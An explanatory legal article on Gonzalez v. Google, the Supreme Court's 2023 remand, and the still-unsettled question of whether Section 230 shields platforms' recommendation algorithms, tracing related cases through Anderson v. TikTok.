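# Gonzalez v. Google: the 2023 Supreme Court remand and the Section 230 question it left open

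## The lawsuit and the question put to the Supreme Court, up to February 2023

*Gonzalez v. Google* is a US lawsuit over terrorist videos on YouTube. It was the first case in which the Supreme Court agreed to interpret Section 230, the 1996 statute (47 U.S.C. 230) that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The justices took the case to decide whether the statute covers recommendation algorithms, software that selects and orders posts or videos for each viewer, usually based on that viewer's past behaviour. They left that question open in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), a three-page opinion issued on May 18, 2023, and sent the case back to the appeals court because the complaint seemed likely to fail for other reasons. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

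### The attack and the complaint

Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American studying in Paris, was eating dinner with friends at a café on November 13, 2015, when three gunmen from the terrorist group ISIS fired on the diners and killed her. The coordinated attacks across the city that day killed 130 people. ISIS claimed responsibility the next day in a written statement and a YouTube video.

Her father sued Google, Twitter and Facebook in June 2016. Other relatives later joined him, and Google, which owns YouTube, became the only defendant. The family relied on the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets Americans injured by international terrorism recover triple damages. Later in 2016, Congress extended the law to cover anyone who aids and abets such an attack by knowingly giving substantial assistance.

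The Ninth Circuit's *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), the ruling that the Supreme Court reviewed, summarized the family's allegations. The family alleged that ISIS used YouTube to recruit and to frighten people. Two of the twelve Paris attackers had allegedly posted links to ISIS recruitment videos, and one of the café gunmen had appeared in such a video in March 2014. According to the complaint, Google knew that ISIS was on the site and took down some accounts, but did little to stop them from reappearing. It also alleged that YouTube's software recommended ISIS videos to users whose viewing history suggested that they would watch them. A separate claim concerned advertising money that Google allegedly shared with ISIS. Most of these allegations were about leaving videos up, but the part that reached the Supreme Court was about recommendations.

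No court ever tested these allegations against evidence. Google filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a court to end a case at the start because the complaint would not entitle the plaintiffs to relief even if its facts were true. The trial court granted the motion, mostly because of Section 230.

### Section 230(c)(1), element by element

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 ruling by a New York trial court. Prodigy, an early online service, had been sued for defamation over messages that a user posted on one of its bulletin boards. Because Prodigy screened posts and removed some of them, the court treated it as a publisher, like a newspaper, and therefore liable for any defamatory posts that remained. A service that moderated nothing would have faced less risk of liability. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden drafted what became Section 230 largely to remove this disincentive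 to moderate.

Subsection (c)(1), a single sentence, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Judges usually split the sentence into three elements, and a defendant must satisfy all three.

The defendant must provide an "interactive computer service", a broad term that covers websites, search engines and social media. It also covers suppliers of software tools that "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content", "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or search, organize and reorganize it, among other things. Anyone who thinks the statute doesn't cover choosing videos for a viewer has to explain why Congress included choosing and organizing in its list of what protected services do.

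The claim must also treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information. Congress defined neither word. Courts agree that this requirement covers any claim, not just defamation, that alleges a breach of a duty arising from the defendant's role as a publisher, but they disagree about what that role includes.

Finally, the information must come from another "information content provider", which means anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. A site that helps to develop a piece of content loses protection for that piece. The leading example is a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision about Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose preferences on the same points from preset answers. The judges held that it had helped to develop the discriminatory answers,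 but not what users wrote unprompted in an open comments box. Under their test, a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

Section 230 is only a defence, so a plaintiff who overcomes it must still prove a violation of another law, here the Anti-Terrorism Act.

### Recommendations in the appeals courts before 2023

The Second Circuit's *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019) was the first of two appeals court rulings that shaped the debate. Hamas had attacked five Americans in Israel between 2014 and 2016, killing four of them. The survivor and the victims' families sued Facebook for giving the group a platform and for steering its posts, pages and members towards sympathetic users. The court ruled against them by two votes to one.

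Judge Droney, writing for the majority, found nothing in the ordinary meaning of "publisher" that excludes a service which matches content to a reader's interests. He reasoned that any arrangement of other people's material matches some of it to readers. A post on a homepage reaches more readers than one placed elsewhere, and sites have long sorted what they show by language and location. Facebook's algorithms might do this better, but Droney thought it would turn the statute "upside down" to withdraw protection from publishers once they became especially good at publishing. He also concluded that Facebook had not developed the posts, since it left them unaltered and applied the same criteria to any subject, "soccer, Picasso, or plumbers". The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Facebook promoted terrorist material because of its subject, so the court did not need to decide what would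 follow if Facebook had done so.

Chief Judge Katzmann, dissenting on this point, compared Facebook to an acquaintance who reads everything a writer has published, calls to say the writer would get along with another author, and passes on her contact details and a link to her works. Katzmann argued that the acquaintance might be a matchmaker but is not acting as the publisher of her books. He relied on the word "the" in the statute, which protects a defendant as the publisher of someone else's information and does not cover everything that publishing companies do. In his view, Facebook's suggestions of friends, groups and events conveyed Facebook's own message that a particular user would like them, and they also built networks of real people. The majority replied that the acquaintance is not an interactive computer service.

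Katzmann's dissent was narrower than its rhetoric suggested. In a footnote, he would have left Facebook's newsfeed algorithm and video recommendations immune, at least on the complaint's thin description. He also thought Section 230 would still bar most ordinary claims, such as defamation, because there the act of publishing itself creates the liability. The Supreme Court refused to hear the families' appeal on May 18, 2020. According to SCOTUSblog's *Force v. Facebook Inc*, the petition had asked whether "publisher" covers only traditional editorial functions, such as accepting or rejecting a submission. That question is close to the one the Court accepted two years later.

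In June 2021 the Ninth Circuit followed *Force* in the Gonzalez family's case (2 F.4th 871). The family argued that their claims enforced a simple duty not to support terrorists, the same duty that would bar Wal-Mart from supplying ISIS with fertilizer or knives. Judge Christen, writing for the majority, answered that the support Google had allegedly given was publication itself.

Christen applied her court's "neutral tools" doctrine to decide whether Google had helped to develop the videos. Under that doctrine, a site does not develop content by offering a tool that treats all content alike in response to what users put in. She relied mainly on two precedents. One protected a dating site that matched profiles. In the other, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the court had held that a message board was immune even though its algorithm recommended groups to users. Wesley Greer had asked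 on the board about buying heroin, received a notification when a dealer replied, bought heroin laced with fentanyl and died. Christen wrote that YouTube's system was more sophisticated than a search engine but the same in principle, since it too selected content based on a user's inputs. The family had not claimed that Google singled out ISIS videos or designed the site to encourage them.

The argument here relies heavily on the comparison with a search engine, which is open to doubt. A viewer whose next video starts automatically has asked for less than someone who types a query.

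Judge Berzon joined the opinion only because *Dyroff* bound her. Otherwise, she would have held that recommending content is not publishing. She wrote that no newspaper ever chose stories for each reader by guessing at that reader's tastes, and that a site that does so acts more like a direct marketer or a recruiter. Judge Gould dissented and would have let the family gather evidence. He tried to distinguish *Dyroff* by the special danger of terrorism. Berzon was sympathetic but thought this distinction unworkable, because selling heroin is also a crime and the drug had killed Greer. Even Judge Christen conceded that subsection (c)(1) protects more than Congress had envisioned.

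Three of the six appeals judges who sat in the two cases believed that, precedent aside, the statute leaves at least some recommendations unprotected. Gould dissented again when the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, in an order available on FindLaw.

### The question and three answers

In October 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, a dispute between two software companies, Justice Clarence Thomas attached a statement urging the Court to consider, in an appropriate case, whether the text of Section 230 supports the broad immunity lower courts had given websites. At common law, a publisher is strictly liable for a libel, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or should have known about it. Thomas suggested a narrower reading in which subsection (c)(1) might only protect a website from being treated as a publisher, so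 that people could still sue a site that knowingly left unlawful material up. He also criticized rulings that protected sites for designing their own features in ways that helped criminals.

On October 3, 2022, the Court granted certiorari, meaning it chose to review the case. The question was whether subsection (c)(1) protects a service when it makes targeted recommendations of other people's content, or only when it performs traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to display or withdraw that content.

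Eric Schnapper, a law professor representing the family, argued that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if the claim is about spreading someone else's content and the harm comes from that content. Encouraging people to watch, he said, is the company's own conduct. He also argued that YouTube creates content when it generates the thumbnails and web addresses that lead to a video, and that it stops acting as an interactive computer service when it sends viewers things they did not request.

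Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, told the justices that publishing content cannot be separated from recommending it (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). She argued that no site can show billions of items at once, so every site must put something first, which implies that the user may want it. If that implication counted as a separate statement by the website, plaintiffs could sue over any display of third-party content by describing it as a recommendation. Google also pointed to the statute's list of tools that pick, choose and organize content. Blatt warned that sites facing such suits would either remove anything doubtful or stop moderating altogether.

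The federal government took a position between the two. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur*, the Department of Justice agreed with Google that Section 230 bars any claim over hosting ISIS videos or failing to remove them. It rejected Thomas's distinction on this point because common law treated distributors as secondary publishers. It also rejected the family's argument about web addresses, because an address only tells a browser where content is. It read the statutory list to mean that sorting videos does not make a site their co-author.

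But they argued that a claim about the recommendation itself was different. If YouTube had put an ISIS video on someone's homepage with the words "You should watch this", those words would be YouTube's own, and the "Up next" column beside a video implies the same thing. They said a court should therefore let such a claim proceed and judge it as if YouTube had recommended videos on another company's site, giving no weight to the fact that YouTube hosted them. In their view, whether the algorithm was neutral made no difference to Section 230, though it might matter a great deal to whether Google had aided and abetted anyone. The government doubted that the family would win on the aiding-and-abetting claim.

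This separation depends on the idea of an implied message. To support that idea, the Department of Justice quoted Katzmann's line about Facebook telling "you, specifically" what you will like. But Katzmann was writing about a set of suggestions that, according to his own footnote, did not include video recommendations. And if an item's place in a column conveys a message, its place in a list of search results would seem to convey one too.

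### The argument of February 21, 2023

The justices raised that difficulty immediately. Thomas, who had written the 2020 statement, spoke first and pressed the family rather than Google, according to the Supreme Court's transcript of *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023). He asked whether YouTube used one algorithm for ISIS videos and another for cooking videos, and Schnapper said that it used the same one. Thomas then asked how showing ISIS videos to people interested in ISIS differed from showing recipes for Uzbek pilaf to people interested in pilaf. Schnapper replied that the statute doesn't mention neutrality. Justice Elena Kagan agreed, but she had a larger concern. Because algorithms arrange nearly everything people see online, she asked whether his position would leave Section 230 meaningless.

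Schnapper answered that automation changes nothing. The law would have applied in the same way, he said, if clerks at Prodigy in 1996 had used file cards to work out who was interested in what. Kagan pointed out that his argument could not be limited to terrorism. It would also expose a company to liability if its algorithm promoted posts that were defamatory or broke some other law. Justice Samuel Alito asked whether YouTube was organizing information, and therefore publishing, unless it displayed its thumbnails purely at random. Schnapper said yes, then tried to limit the concession to the thumbnails themselves.

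The Washington Examiner's *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) reported that evening that the family's case did not appear to sway a majority. Kagan found merit in both sides' arguments. She said that other industries bear the costs of their conduct, and she was not sure why technology companies should be exempt. But she doubted that a court was the right body to change that. She said, to laughter, that the justices were not the nine greatest experts on the internet, and suggested that the job might belong to Congress.

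## The decision of May 18, 2023 and the reactions to it

The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* and *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* on May 18, 2023. *Taamneh*, argued the day after *Gonzalez*, was also about ISIS and social media, but the justices were not asked to interpret Section 230 in that case. Their short opinion in *Gonzalez* rests almost entirely on their holding in *Taamneh*.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

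In the first hours of 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under 18 U.S.C. 2333(d)(2), the aiding-and-abetting provision that the Gonzalez family also used. The trial judge dismissed the complaint because it did not describe aiding and abetting. The Ninth Circuit revived it in the same 2021 opinion that rejected the Gonzalez family's claims. The two complaints concerned much the same conduct, but the outcomes differed largely because the judges applied Section 230 only to the Gonzalez complaint.

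Justice Thomas wrote the opinion in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) for all nine justices. According to the Supreme Court's official summary, Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 appeals court decision that held a burglar's partner liable for a murder the burglar committed during a break-in, because she had knowingly helped him by keeping his accounts. Under *Halberstam*, a plaintiff must show that the person the defendant helped committed a wrongful act, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in unlawful activity, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act. Thomas accepted that the Taamneh family had alleged the first two, but the family lost on the third.

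*Halberstam* lists six factors for judging whether help is substantial, including its amount, its duration and the defendant's state of mind. Thomas faulted the Ninth Circuit for treating the factors as unrelated, since he read them all as ways to identify "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Courts must weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other. The defendant must also have helped with the attack that injured the plaintiffs. Helping ISIS in general is not enough, unless the help is so pervasive and deliberate that it amounts to aiding every attack the group commits.

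The complaint fell well short of this. It did not allege that the gunman or ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the companies had given ISIS special treatment. Thomas thought that creating a platform was no more culpable than creating email or mobile phones. He wrote that the recommendation algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", and that matching some ISIS videos with some users did not turn "passive assistance into active abetting". The remaining allegation was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS, but the family had identified no legal duty to expel customers who use a service for unlawful ends.

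"Passive" is the most contestable word in this reasoning. A system that selects a video and shows it to someone who did not ask for it is acting, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms "Passive Nonfeasance"?* criticized the Court on this point. Thomas's answer, as the law firm Akerman summarized it, was that once the companies had set their systems running, they at most stood back and watched. This is a reasonable judgment about blame, which depends on what the companies chose to do about ISIS, but a less convincing description of what the software does.

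In allegations that concerned only Google, the family said that the company had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for advertising and shared the proceeds with the group. But the complaint did not include the amount of money shared, the number of accounts Google had approved or the content of the videos, so the justices found no substantial assistance there either.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion and added two paragraphs to limit it. She noted that the same lawyers had filed both complaints and that both cases had reached the Court without any factual record. The Court's description of the platforms and their algorithms therefore relied on what the two complaints alleged, and she wrote that other allegations and records might lead to different conclusions. She also cautioned that the common-law principles in the opinion might not apply in other areas of law. Thomas had qualified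 his remark about agnostic algorithms with the words "as presented here". Even so, Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, suggested that companies might be able to cite the remark in their defense in suits on other subjects.

Thomas's opinion in Taamneh does not interpret Section 230. He asked whether the companies had culpably taken part in a terrorist attack, while the question under Section 230 is whether a claim treats a company as the publisher or speaker of someone else's information. The answers can differ. If a website's staff deliberately promoted a post they knew to be libellous, they would plainly be to blame, but a court would still have to decide whether promoting the post counted as publishing it. The Department of Justice had treated the two questions separately in its Gonzalez brief, and the justices in Taamneh considered an algorithm's neutrality only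 in deciding the aiding-and-abetting claim.

### The three pages in Gonzalez

The Gonzalez opinion (598 U.S. 617) is per curiam, meaning it names no justice as its author. The Supreme Court first noted that the family's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the allegations behind the family's aiding-and-abetting claim were "materially identical" to those in Taamneh. Since the Taamneh complaint failed, the Gonzalez complaint appeared to fail as well.

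The justices then turned to the claims that Google had shared revenue with ISIS. The Ninth Circuit had held in 2021 that Section 230 did not bar these claims, because they concerned payments rather than the publication of videos, but it rejected them on other grounds. A conspiracy claim requires an agreement, and the family had not plausibly alleged that Google reached one with ISIS. The family had also not plausibly alleged that Google's acts were intended to intimidate a population or influence a government, as required for Google to be directly liable for an act of terrorism. The family did not ask the Supreme Court to review these holdings, so the justices took them as given.

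The Court concluded that the complaint appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief" and declined to address whether Section 230 applied to it. It vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for that court to reconsider the complaint in light of Taamneh.

The Court hedged its opinion with "appears", "seems" and "much (if not all)", and it had reason to be cautious. The family had also accused Google of directly supporting terrorism by hosting and recommending videos. The Ninth Circuit had rejected that claim under Section 230 alone and had considered terrorist intent only for the revenue-sharing allegations. The lack of intent it found there would probably also defeat the claim about hosting and recommending videos, but no appeals court had ruled on that question.

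An example shows why the justices could stop there. Suppose a video site recommends a user's clip accusing a dentist of fraud, and the dentist sues the site for defamation. If the accusation is false, assume she can prove everything defamation law requires. If it is true, she has no claim, because truth is a defence.

| | Section 230 covers the recommendation | Section 230 does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
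| The accusation is false, so the claim is valid | The site wins | The dentist wins |
| The accusation is true, so the claim is invalid | The site wins | The site wins |

Immunity changes the result only when the claim is valid. The Gonzalez complaint appeared to belong in the bottom row, where Google would win under either reading of the statute. The table leaves out the cost of litigation. A site that can invoke Section 230 at the start may never have to argue whether the accusation was true, which matters a good deal to a small company.

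The Court therefore did not decide whether recommending a video is part of publishing it or is the platform's own speech. It also did not address a point Justice Neil Gorsuch had raised at argument, when, according to the law firm Proskauer, he indicated that content generated by artificial intelligence would fall outside Section 230. The justices expressly left open whether any of the family's claims could survive and whether the family could amend its complaint. The trial court had offered the family a last chance to amend the revenue-sharing claims in 2018, but the family had appealed instead. In Taamneh, by contrast, the justices reversed, and that family had no further opportunity to rewrite its complaint.

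### What the Court cancelled and what still bound lower courts

The justices vacated a Ninth Circuit judgment in Google's favour, so that court's 2021 holding that Section 230 protected YouTube's recommendations no longer bound anyone. The news site Semafor wrongly reported that the justices had left a lower court ruling in place.

The decision barely changed the law on recommendations in practice. Judge Christen had based her 2021 opinion on *Dyroff*, the case about the heroin message board, and *Dyroff* still bound trial judges throughout the Ninth Circuit. Gottlieb, Jehl, Nathan and colleagues (2023) concluded that the circuit's law had returned to its earlier state, citing *Dyroff*, the Roommates.com decision and *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), which protected Yelp's practice of turning users' reviews into star ratings. They were lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, which had filed a brief in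 the case for a group of internet law scholars. The neutral-tools doctrine and the material-contribution test therefore still applied in the Ninth Circuit. *Force v. Facebook* remained the law in the Second Circuit because the Supreme Court had not reviewed it in this case.

The status of the revenue-sharing holding is less clear. Eric Goldman, a law professor who had filed a brief in Gonzalez, pointed out a year later that the Supreme Court never discussed whether the Ninth Circuit had been right to put revenue sharing outside Section 230 (Goldman, 2024, *What Happened to Gonzalez v. Google After the SCOTUS Decision?*). He assumed that the vacatur had removed this exception but did not know whether judges would go on using it. A vacated opinion is not binding, but judges can still find it persuasive. If courts read the exception broadly, a service might lose protection whenever it pays the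 people who post on it, as YouTube does on a large scale. Goldman worried that services would then stop paying them. But the holding can also be read as covering only claims in which the payment itself is the unlawful act, which fits the Ninth Circuit's reasoning better.

### Did the ruling leave Section 230 "intact"?

Google welcomed the decisions. Its general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, said the companies, scholars, creators and civil society groups that had supported it would "be reassured by this result", according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Keeps Social Media Legal Shield in Google Win*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the outcome "a huge win for free speech on the internet". Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress, an industry group that represents Google among others, told First Amendment Watch the two cases were "effectively dead in the water" and unlikely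 to change anything about Section 230.

Many people described the result as leaving the statute intact. Kate Tummarello, who directed the startup advocacy group Engine, said in its *Statement on Gonzalez v. Google* that the Court had "left intact a critical law" that protects small companies from ruinous lawsuits. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Declines to Make It Easier to Sue Social Media Companies* used nearly the same words from a much less friendly position. The Willkie lawyers also used "intact" in their headline, but added "for now".

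The decision did not narrow Section 230's protections, and platforms could still rely on the older appeals court precedents. Calling the protections "intact" is accurate in that sense, but misleading if it suggests that the Supreme Court examined and approved them. Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision* is more exact, stating that the protections for recommendations remained in place "as decided by lower courts". The justices declined to address how Section 230 applied and vacated the one ruling on the subject before them, so a later court can't cite Gonzalez as authority for either side.

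Defenders and critics of broad immunity also drew opposite lessons from the complaint's failure even without Section 230 being applied. John Bergmayer, legal director of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had filed a brief arguing that the statute covers recommendations, said that people often forget it is "only a liability shield". He argued that weakening it would mostly let people spend money on cases they were going to lose anyway, and that smaller platforms could least afford to fight them. He said Congress should deal with the power of the largest platforms through antitrust and competition law.

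The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, thought the decisions showed that technology companies can win without "overbroad interpretations" of Section 230. It was dissatisfied with the Court's narrow focus on terrorism law because algorithms can cause other harms, such as when advertising systems discriminate against users of color.

The history of Taamneh partly supports Bergmayer. The companies won on the merits, but only after losing in the Ninth Circuit and taking the case to the Supreme Court, about six years after the family sued. Few small websites could do that. EPIC's point is stronger for claims other than terrorism, where the tests for liability may be easier to meet and immunity may be the only thing protecting a company that did wrong.

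Some commentators looked for other motives. The Nation's *The Supreme Court Has Decided Not to Break the Internet* agreed with Thomas that the families' standard was too broad, but also offered what it called a more cynical reading, that the conservative justices were protecting large corporations. It cited no evidence for this from the opinions, which the three liberal justices had also joined. Ben Lennett, then managing editor of Tech Policy Press, thought the conservative justices might have been saving their arguments for pending challenges to Florida and Texas laws restricting how platforms moderate content. Lennett warned that those cases "may yet severely weaken" Section 230.

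### Prudence or evasion

Legal scholars argued about whether the Court should have answered the question it had agreed to decide. Kate Klonick, a law professor, called the Gonzalez ruling great news for the future of the internet. Shane Tews and Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the two decisions showed the Court's "penchant for minimalism", the practice of saying no more than a case requires. One argument for restraint is that a mistaken ruling on recommendations would affect nearly every website, while a narrow ruling leaves Congress free to act.

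The Harvard Law Review's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a comment on the two cases, quoted these reactions and rejected them. It called the Court's silence on Section 230 "judicial irresponsibility". Lower courts had usually settled immunity first, because the statute is meant to protect websites from lawsuits as well as damages. The comment argued that the justices, by going straight to the merits, had left judges unsure when they may skip the immunity question. It also argued that this uncertainty would push platforms to remove lawful posts, and that material from the Middle East would be affected most because platforms often mistake it for terrorist content. In response to concerns about expertise, it argued that deciding what "publisher" means requires interpreting a statute, which judges do all the time. It added that Congress had tried for years to amend Section 230 without success.

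The complaint about the order of questions is not very strong. The trial judge in Taamneh had already gone straight to the merits. The comment acknowledged in a footnote that the Supreme Court lets judges take the easier question first when government officials claim immunity from damages. The justices had also agreed to hear Taamneh, so they had to interpret the aiding-and-abetting law in any case.

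The comment is more persuasive about guidance. The Court had picked this case for its Section 230 question and received almost eighty outside briefs, but left the question unanswered. Klonick counted 236,471 words of outside briefing for a 565-word decision. But the comment's proposed alternative, a narrow ruling on whether YouTube creates content when it generates thumbnails, would not have helped much, because the justices could have rejected that theory and still left lower courts to disagree about recommendations.

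### The case after the remand

On July 3, 2023, the three Ninth Circuit judges who had decided the case in 2021 sent it back to the trial court in a one-sentence order. They did not revisit Section 230.

The family then stopped relying on the Anti-Terrorism Act. The Northern District of California's *Gonzalez et al v. Twitter, Inc. et al* (2024) records that the family asked in February 2024 to file a complaint with two new claims. One relied on an article of the French Civil Code that requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it. The other alleged negligence under California law, partly on the theory that Google had violated the federal criminal statute against giving material support to terrorists. The family said it had not made these claims earlier because the Anti-Terrorism Act had seemed "such a perfect fit".

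Other plaintiffs' claims under the Act also failed. In the Ninth Circuit's *Kimberly Copeland v. Twitter, Inc., et al*, decided in April 2024, plaintiffs in three similar cases against the same companies asked for permission to amend their complaints after *Taamneh*. The judges refused because the plaintiffs still had not alleged knowing and substantial assistance and amendment would be futile.

The Act had been the reason a federal court could hear the Gonzalez family's case, so the family needed another basis for jurisdiction after dropping it. Federal courts can generally hear a private lawsuit only if it raises a question of federal law or if no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant. On July 8, 2024, Chief Magistrate Judge Donna Ryu ruled that the new complaint met neither condition. The family could win its negligence claim under California law alone, so the claim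 did not depend on the federal criminal statute. Google is a citizen of California and Delaware, and Nohemi Gonzalez had been a citizen of California, as were her mother and one of her brothers when they joined the suit. The family proposed removing the mother and brother from the case and adding them back as residents of New Mexico. Ryu held that Supreme Court precedent did not allow this, denied permission to amend and closed the case.

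A different panel upheld her decision on November 6, 2025, in the Ninth Circuit's *Gonzalez v. Google Inc* (2025), an unpublished ruling that sets no precedent. Like her, the judges ruled only on jurisdiction, holding that the federal courts could not hear the new claims. They did not decide whether Google was liable, despite the headline of Swift (2025), *US appeals court affirms Google not liable for 2015 terrorist attack*. Swift reported that the ruling might "close the door" on the lawsuit. In theory the family could still have sued in a state court, but Goldman had noted in 2024 that the time limits had surely expired years before.

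## Anderson v. TikTok and the appeals courts' disagreement over recommendations, 2024 to 2026

The Florida and Texas laws that Lennett had mentioned reached the Supreme Court in 2024. They restricted how large platforms remove, rank and label users' posts, and NetChoice had challenged them under the First Amendment. The justices did not interpret Section 230, but one appeals court used what they wrote about feeds to reach a new answer to the question left open in *Gonzalez*. A second appeals court has since reached the opposite result, and a third has rejected the first court's reasoning.

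### Feeds as expression in Moody v. NetChoice

Justice Kagan wrote the US Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, issued on July 1, 2024. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had looked only at the main feeds of the biggest platforms, although the laws might also reach services such as Gmail, Etsy or Uber. To guide those courts, Kagan explained why Texas could probably not enforce its law against Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage. Under earlier decisions, a state may not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply or parade organizers to admit a group they want to leave out. Kagan concluded that selecting and arranging other people's speech is "expressive activity of its own". Facebook and YouTube do this, she wrote, by writing algorithms that apply their rules about content they disfavour, such as hate speech or advocacy of terrorism.

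In a footnote, the US Supreme Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want "without any regard to independent content standards". But Kagan also acknowledged that platforms mostly select posts by a user's interests and past activity. Most real feeds therefore combine predictions about the user with content rules, and she did not say how much a feed must rely on content rules to count as expression.

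### Nylah Anderson and the Third Circuit's argument

Eight weeks later, on August 27, 2024, three Third Circuit judges applied *Moody* to Section 230 in *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024) (116 F.4th 180). The case concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old TikTok user. The app opens on a "For You Page", a stream of videos that TikTok's algorithm picks for each user without the user searching for them. One video it picked for Nylah showed the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out and urge viewers to film themselves doing the same. Nylah tried it. Her mother found her unresponsive in a closet at their home near Philadelphia, and Nylah died five days later, according to ABC News' *US appeals court revives a lawsuit against TikTok*.

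Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, for negligence and for supplying a defective product. She alleged that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was showing it to children, and that several had died after seeing it on their For You Pages. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2022 under Section 230.

Judge Patty Shwartz, writing for the majority, revived it. Her argument has five premises:

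1. Section 230 protects a service only when someone sues it over information "provided by another". It does not protect the service's own expression, which she called first-party speech.
2. Under *Moody*, a platform that compiles other people's posts according to its own editorial judgments is engaged in its own expression.
3. TikTok's algorithm compiles the For You Page in this way.
4. What counts as a platform's own expression under the First Amendment also counts as first-party speech under Section 230.
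5. Anderson's claims rest on TikTok's recommendation of the video.

It follows that Section 230 does not bar those claims.

The third premise depends on whether TikTok's algorithm is the kind that Kagan's footnote in *Moody* set aside. Shwartz concluded that it was not, largely because TikTok had conceded that the complaint described an algorithm "indistinguishable" from those in *Moody*, one that did not respond solely to users' behaviour. Without that concession, the premise would have needed more support. Shwartz noted that the algorithm used age, other demographics and metadata as well as online activity, but a child's age is still a fact about the child, and she did not identify any content standard of TikTok's that had shaped Nylah's feed.

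Shwartz also limited the holding, which depended on TikTok having promoted the video without any specific request from Nylah. If Nylah had found it through the search box, Shwartz wrote, TikTok might look more like a repository of other people's videos, and she left that case open. In another footnote, she acknowledged that the decision might be in tension with her own court's precedent and might depart from rulings in seven other circuits, including *Force* and *Dyroff*, all issued before *Moody*.

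The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so it did not establish that TikTok had done anything wrong. The case went back to the trial court, which also had to decide whether Section 230 barred any claims that did not depend on the algorithm. Anderson's lawyers had acknowledged that merely making the video available on the app might well be protected.

### Judge Matey's different route

Judge Matey agreed that the suit over recommendations could go ahead, but he did not rely on *Moody*. He avoided the terms "first-party speech" and "third-party speech" because he thought they confuse the statute's language with the Constitution's.

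Matey relied instead on the common-law distinction between publishers and distributors, which Justice Thomas had raised in 2020 and which makes a distributor's liability depend on knowledge. Telegraph companies, for example, were usually not liable for the messages they carried unless they knew a message was harmful. Two early internet rulings, one against Prodigy and a 1991 ruling in favour of CompuServe, another online service, had used the same distinction, and Matey thought Congress must have had it in mind when it wrote "publisher" in 1996. In his separate opinion, he therefore sorted Anderson's claims into three groups. He concluded that Section 230 bars claims that TikTok hosted the videos, but not claims that it kept hosting them after learning that they were killing children, or that it recommended them to Nylah, which he regarded as TikTok's own conduct.

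TikTok had pointed to the statute's list of tools that choose and organize content. Matey answered that the list only helps define who can claim protection and provides no immunity by itself. He also quoted Daniel Solove, a privacy law professor, who had written in 2021 that courts, "in a bout of free speech zeal", had read the statute far more broadly than Congress wrote it.

Matey's approach would expose platforms to more suits than the majority's, because it also covers videos the platform did not recommend. Anyone could give a platform knowledge of a post by complaining about it, and the platform's safest response would be to delete the post, whether or not it is harmful. Courts have made this objection to distributor liability since the 1990s. The objection is weaker in a case like Anderson's, where the plaintiff alleges that TikTok already knew of several deaths.

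### Does the conclusion follow?

The majority's fourth premise is its weakest, and Shwartz covered it in a single sentence beginning "Given the Supreme Court's observations". In support, she cited a dissent Thomas wrote the day after *Moody*, when the Court refused to hear a case against Snap, which runs Snapchat. Thomas complained that platforms claim responsibility for their sites to gain constitutional protection but deny it to avoid liability.

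The two positions are compatible, though the complaint about the companies may be fair. A feed can be TikTok's expression as a compilation while each video in it remains information that somebody else provided. A newspaper's letters page works the same way. The editor's selection is the newspaper's own expression, which is why a state can't dictate it, but each letter is still the work of the reader who sent it. Someone libeled in a letter can sue the newspaper for publishing it, and that suit treats the newspaper as the publisher of another person's words. Section 230 exists to block that kind of suit when the publisher is a website.

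The premise also conflicts with Congress's purpose in writing Section 230. In *Moody*, the clearest sign that a feed was expressive was that the platform removed or demoted posts under its own rules. If that makes a feed first-party speech under Section 230, a site risks its immunity by moderating. Congress wrote the statute after the Prodigy ruling to remove that risk. Shwartz's limit to unrequested recommendations would reduce the effect, but it does not follow from her premises, since a moderated search page also reflects the site's judgments.

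The argument is stronger for claims that the compilation itself caused the harm. A long run of similar videos may affect a viewer in a way that no single video would, and the platform alone is responsible for the sequence. Anderson's case fits this version less well, because one video was enough to show Nylah what to do.

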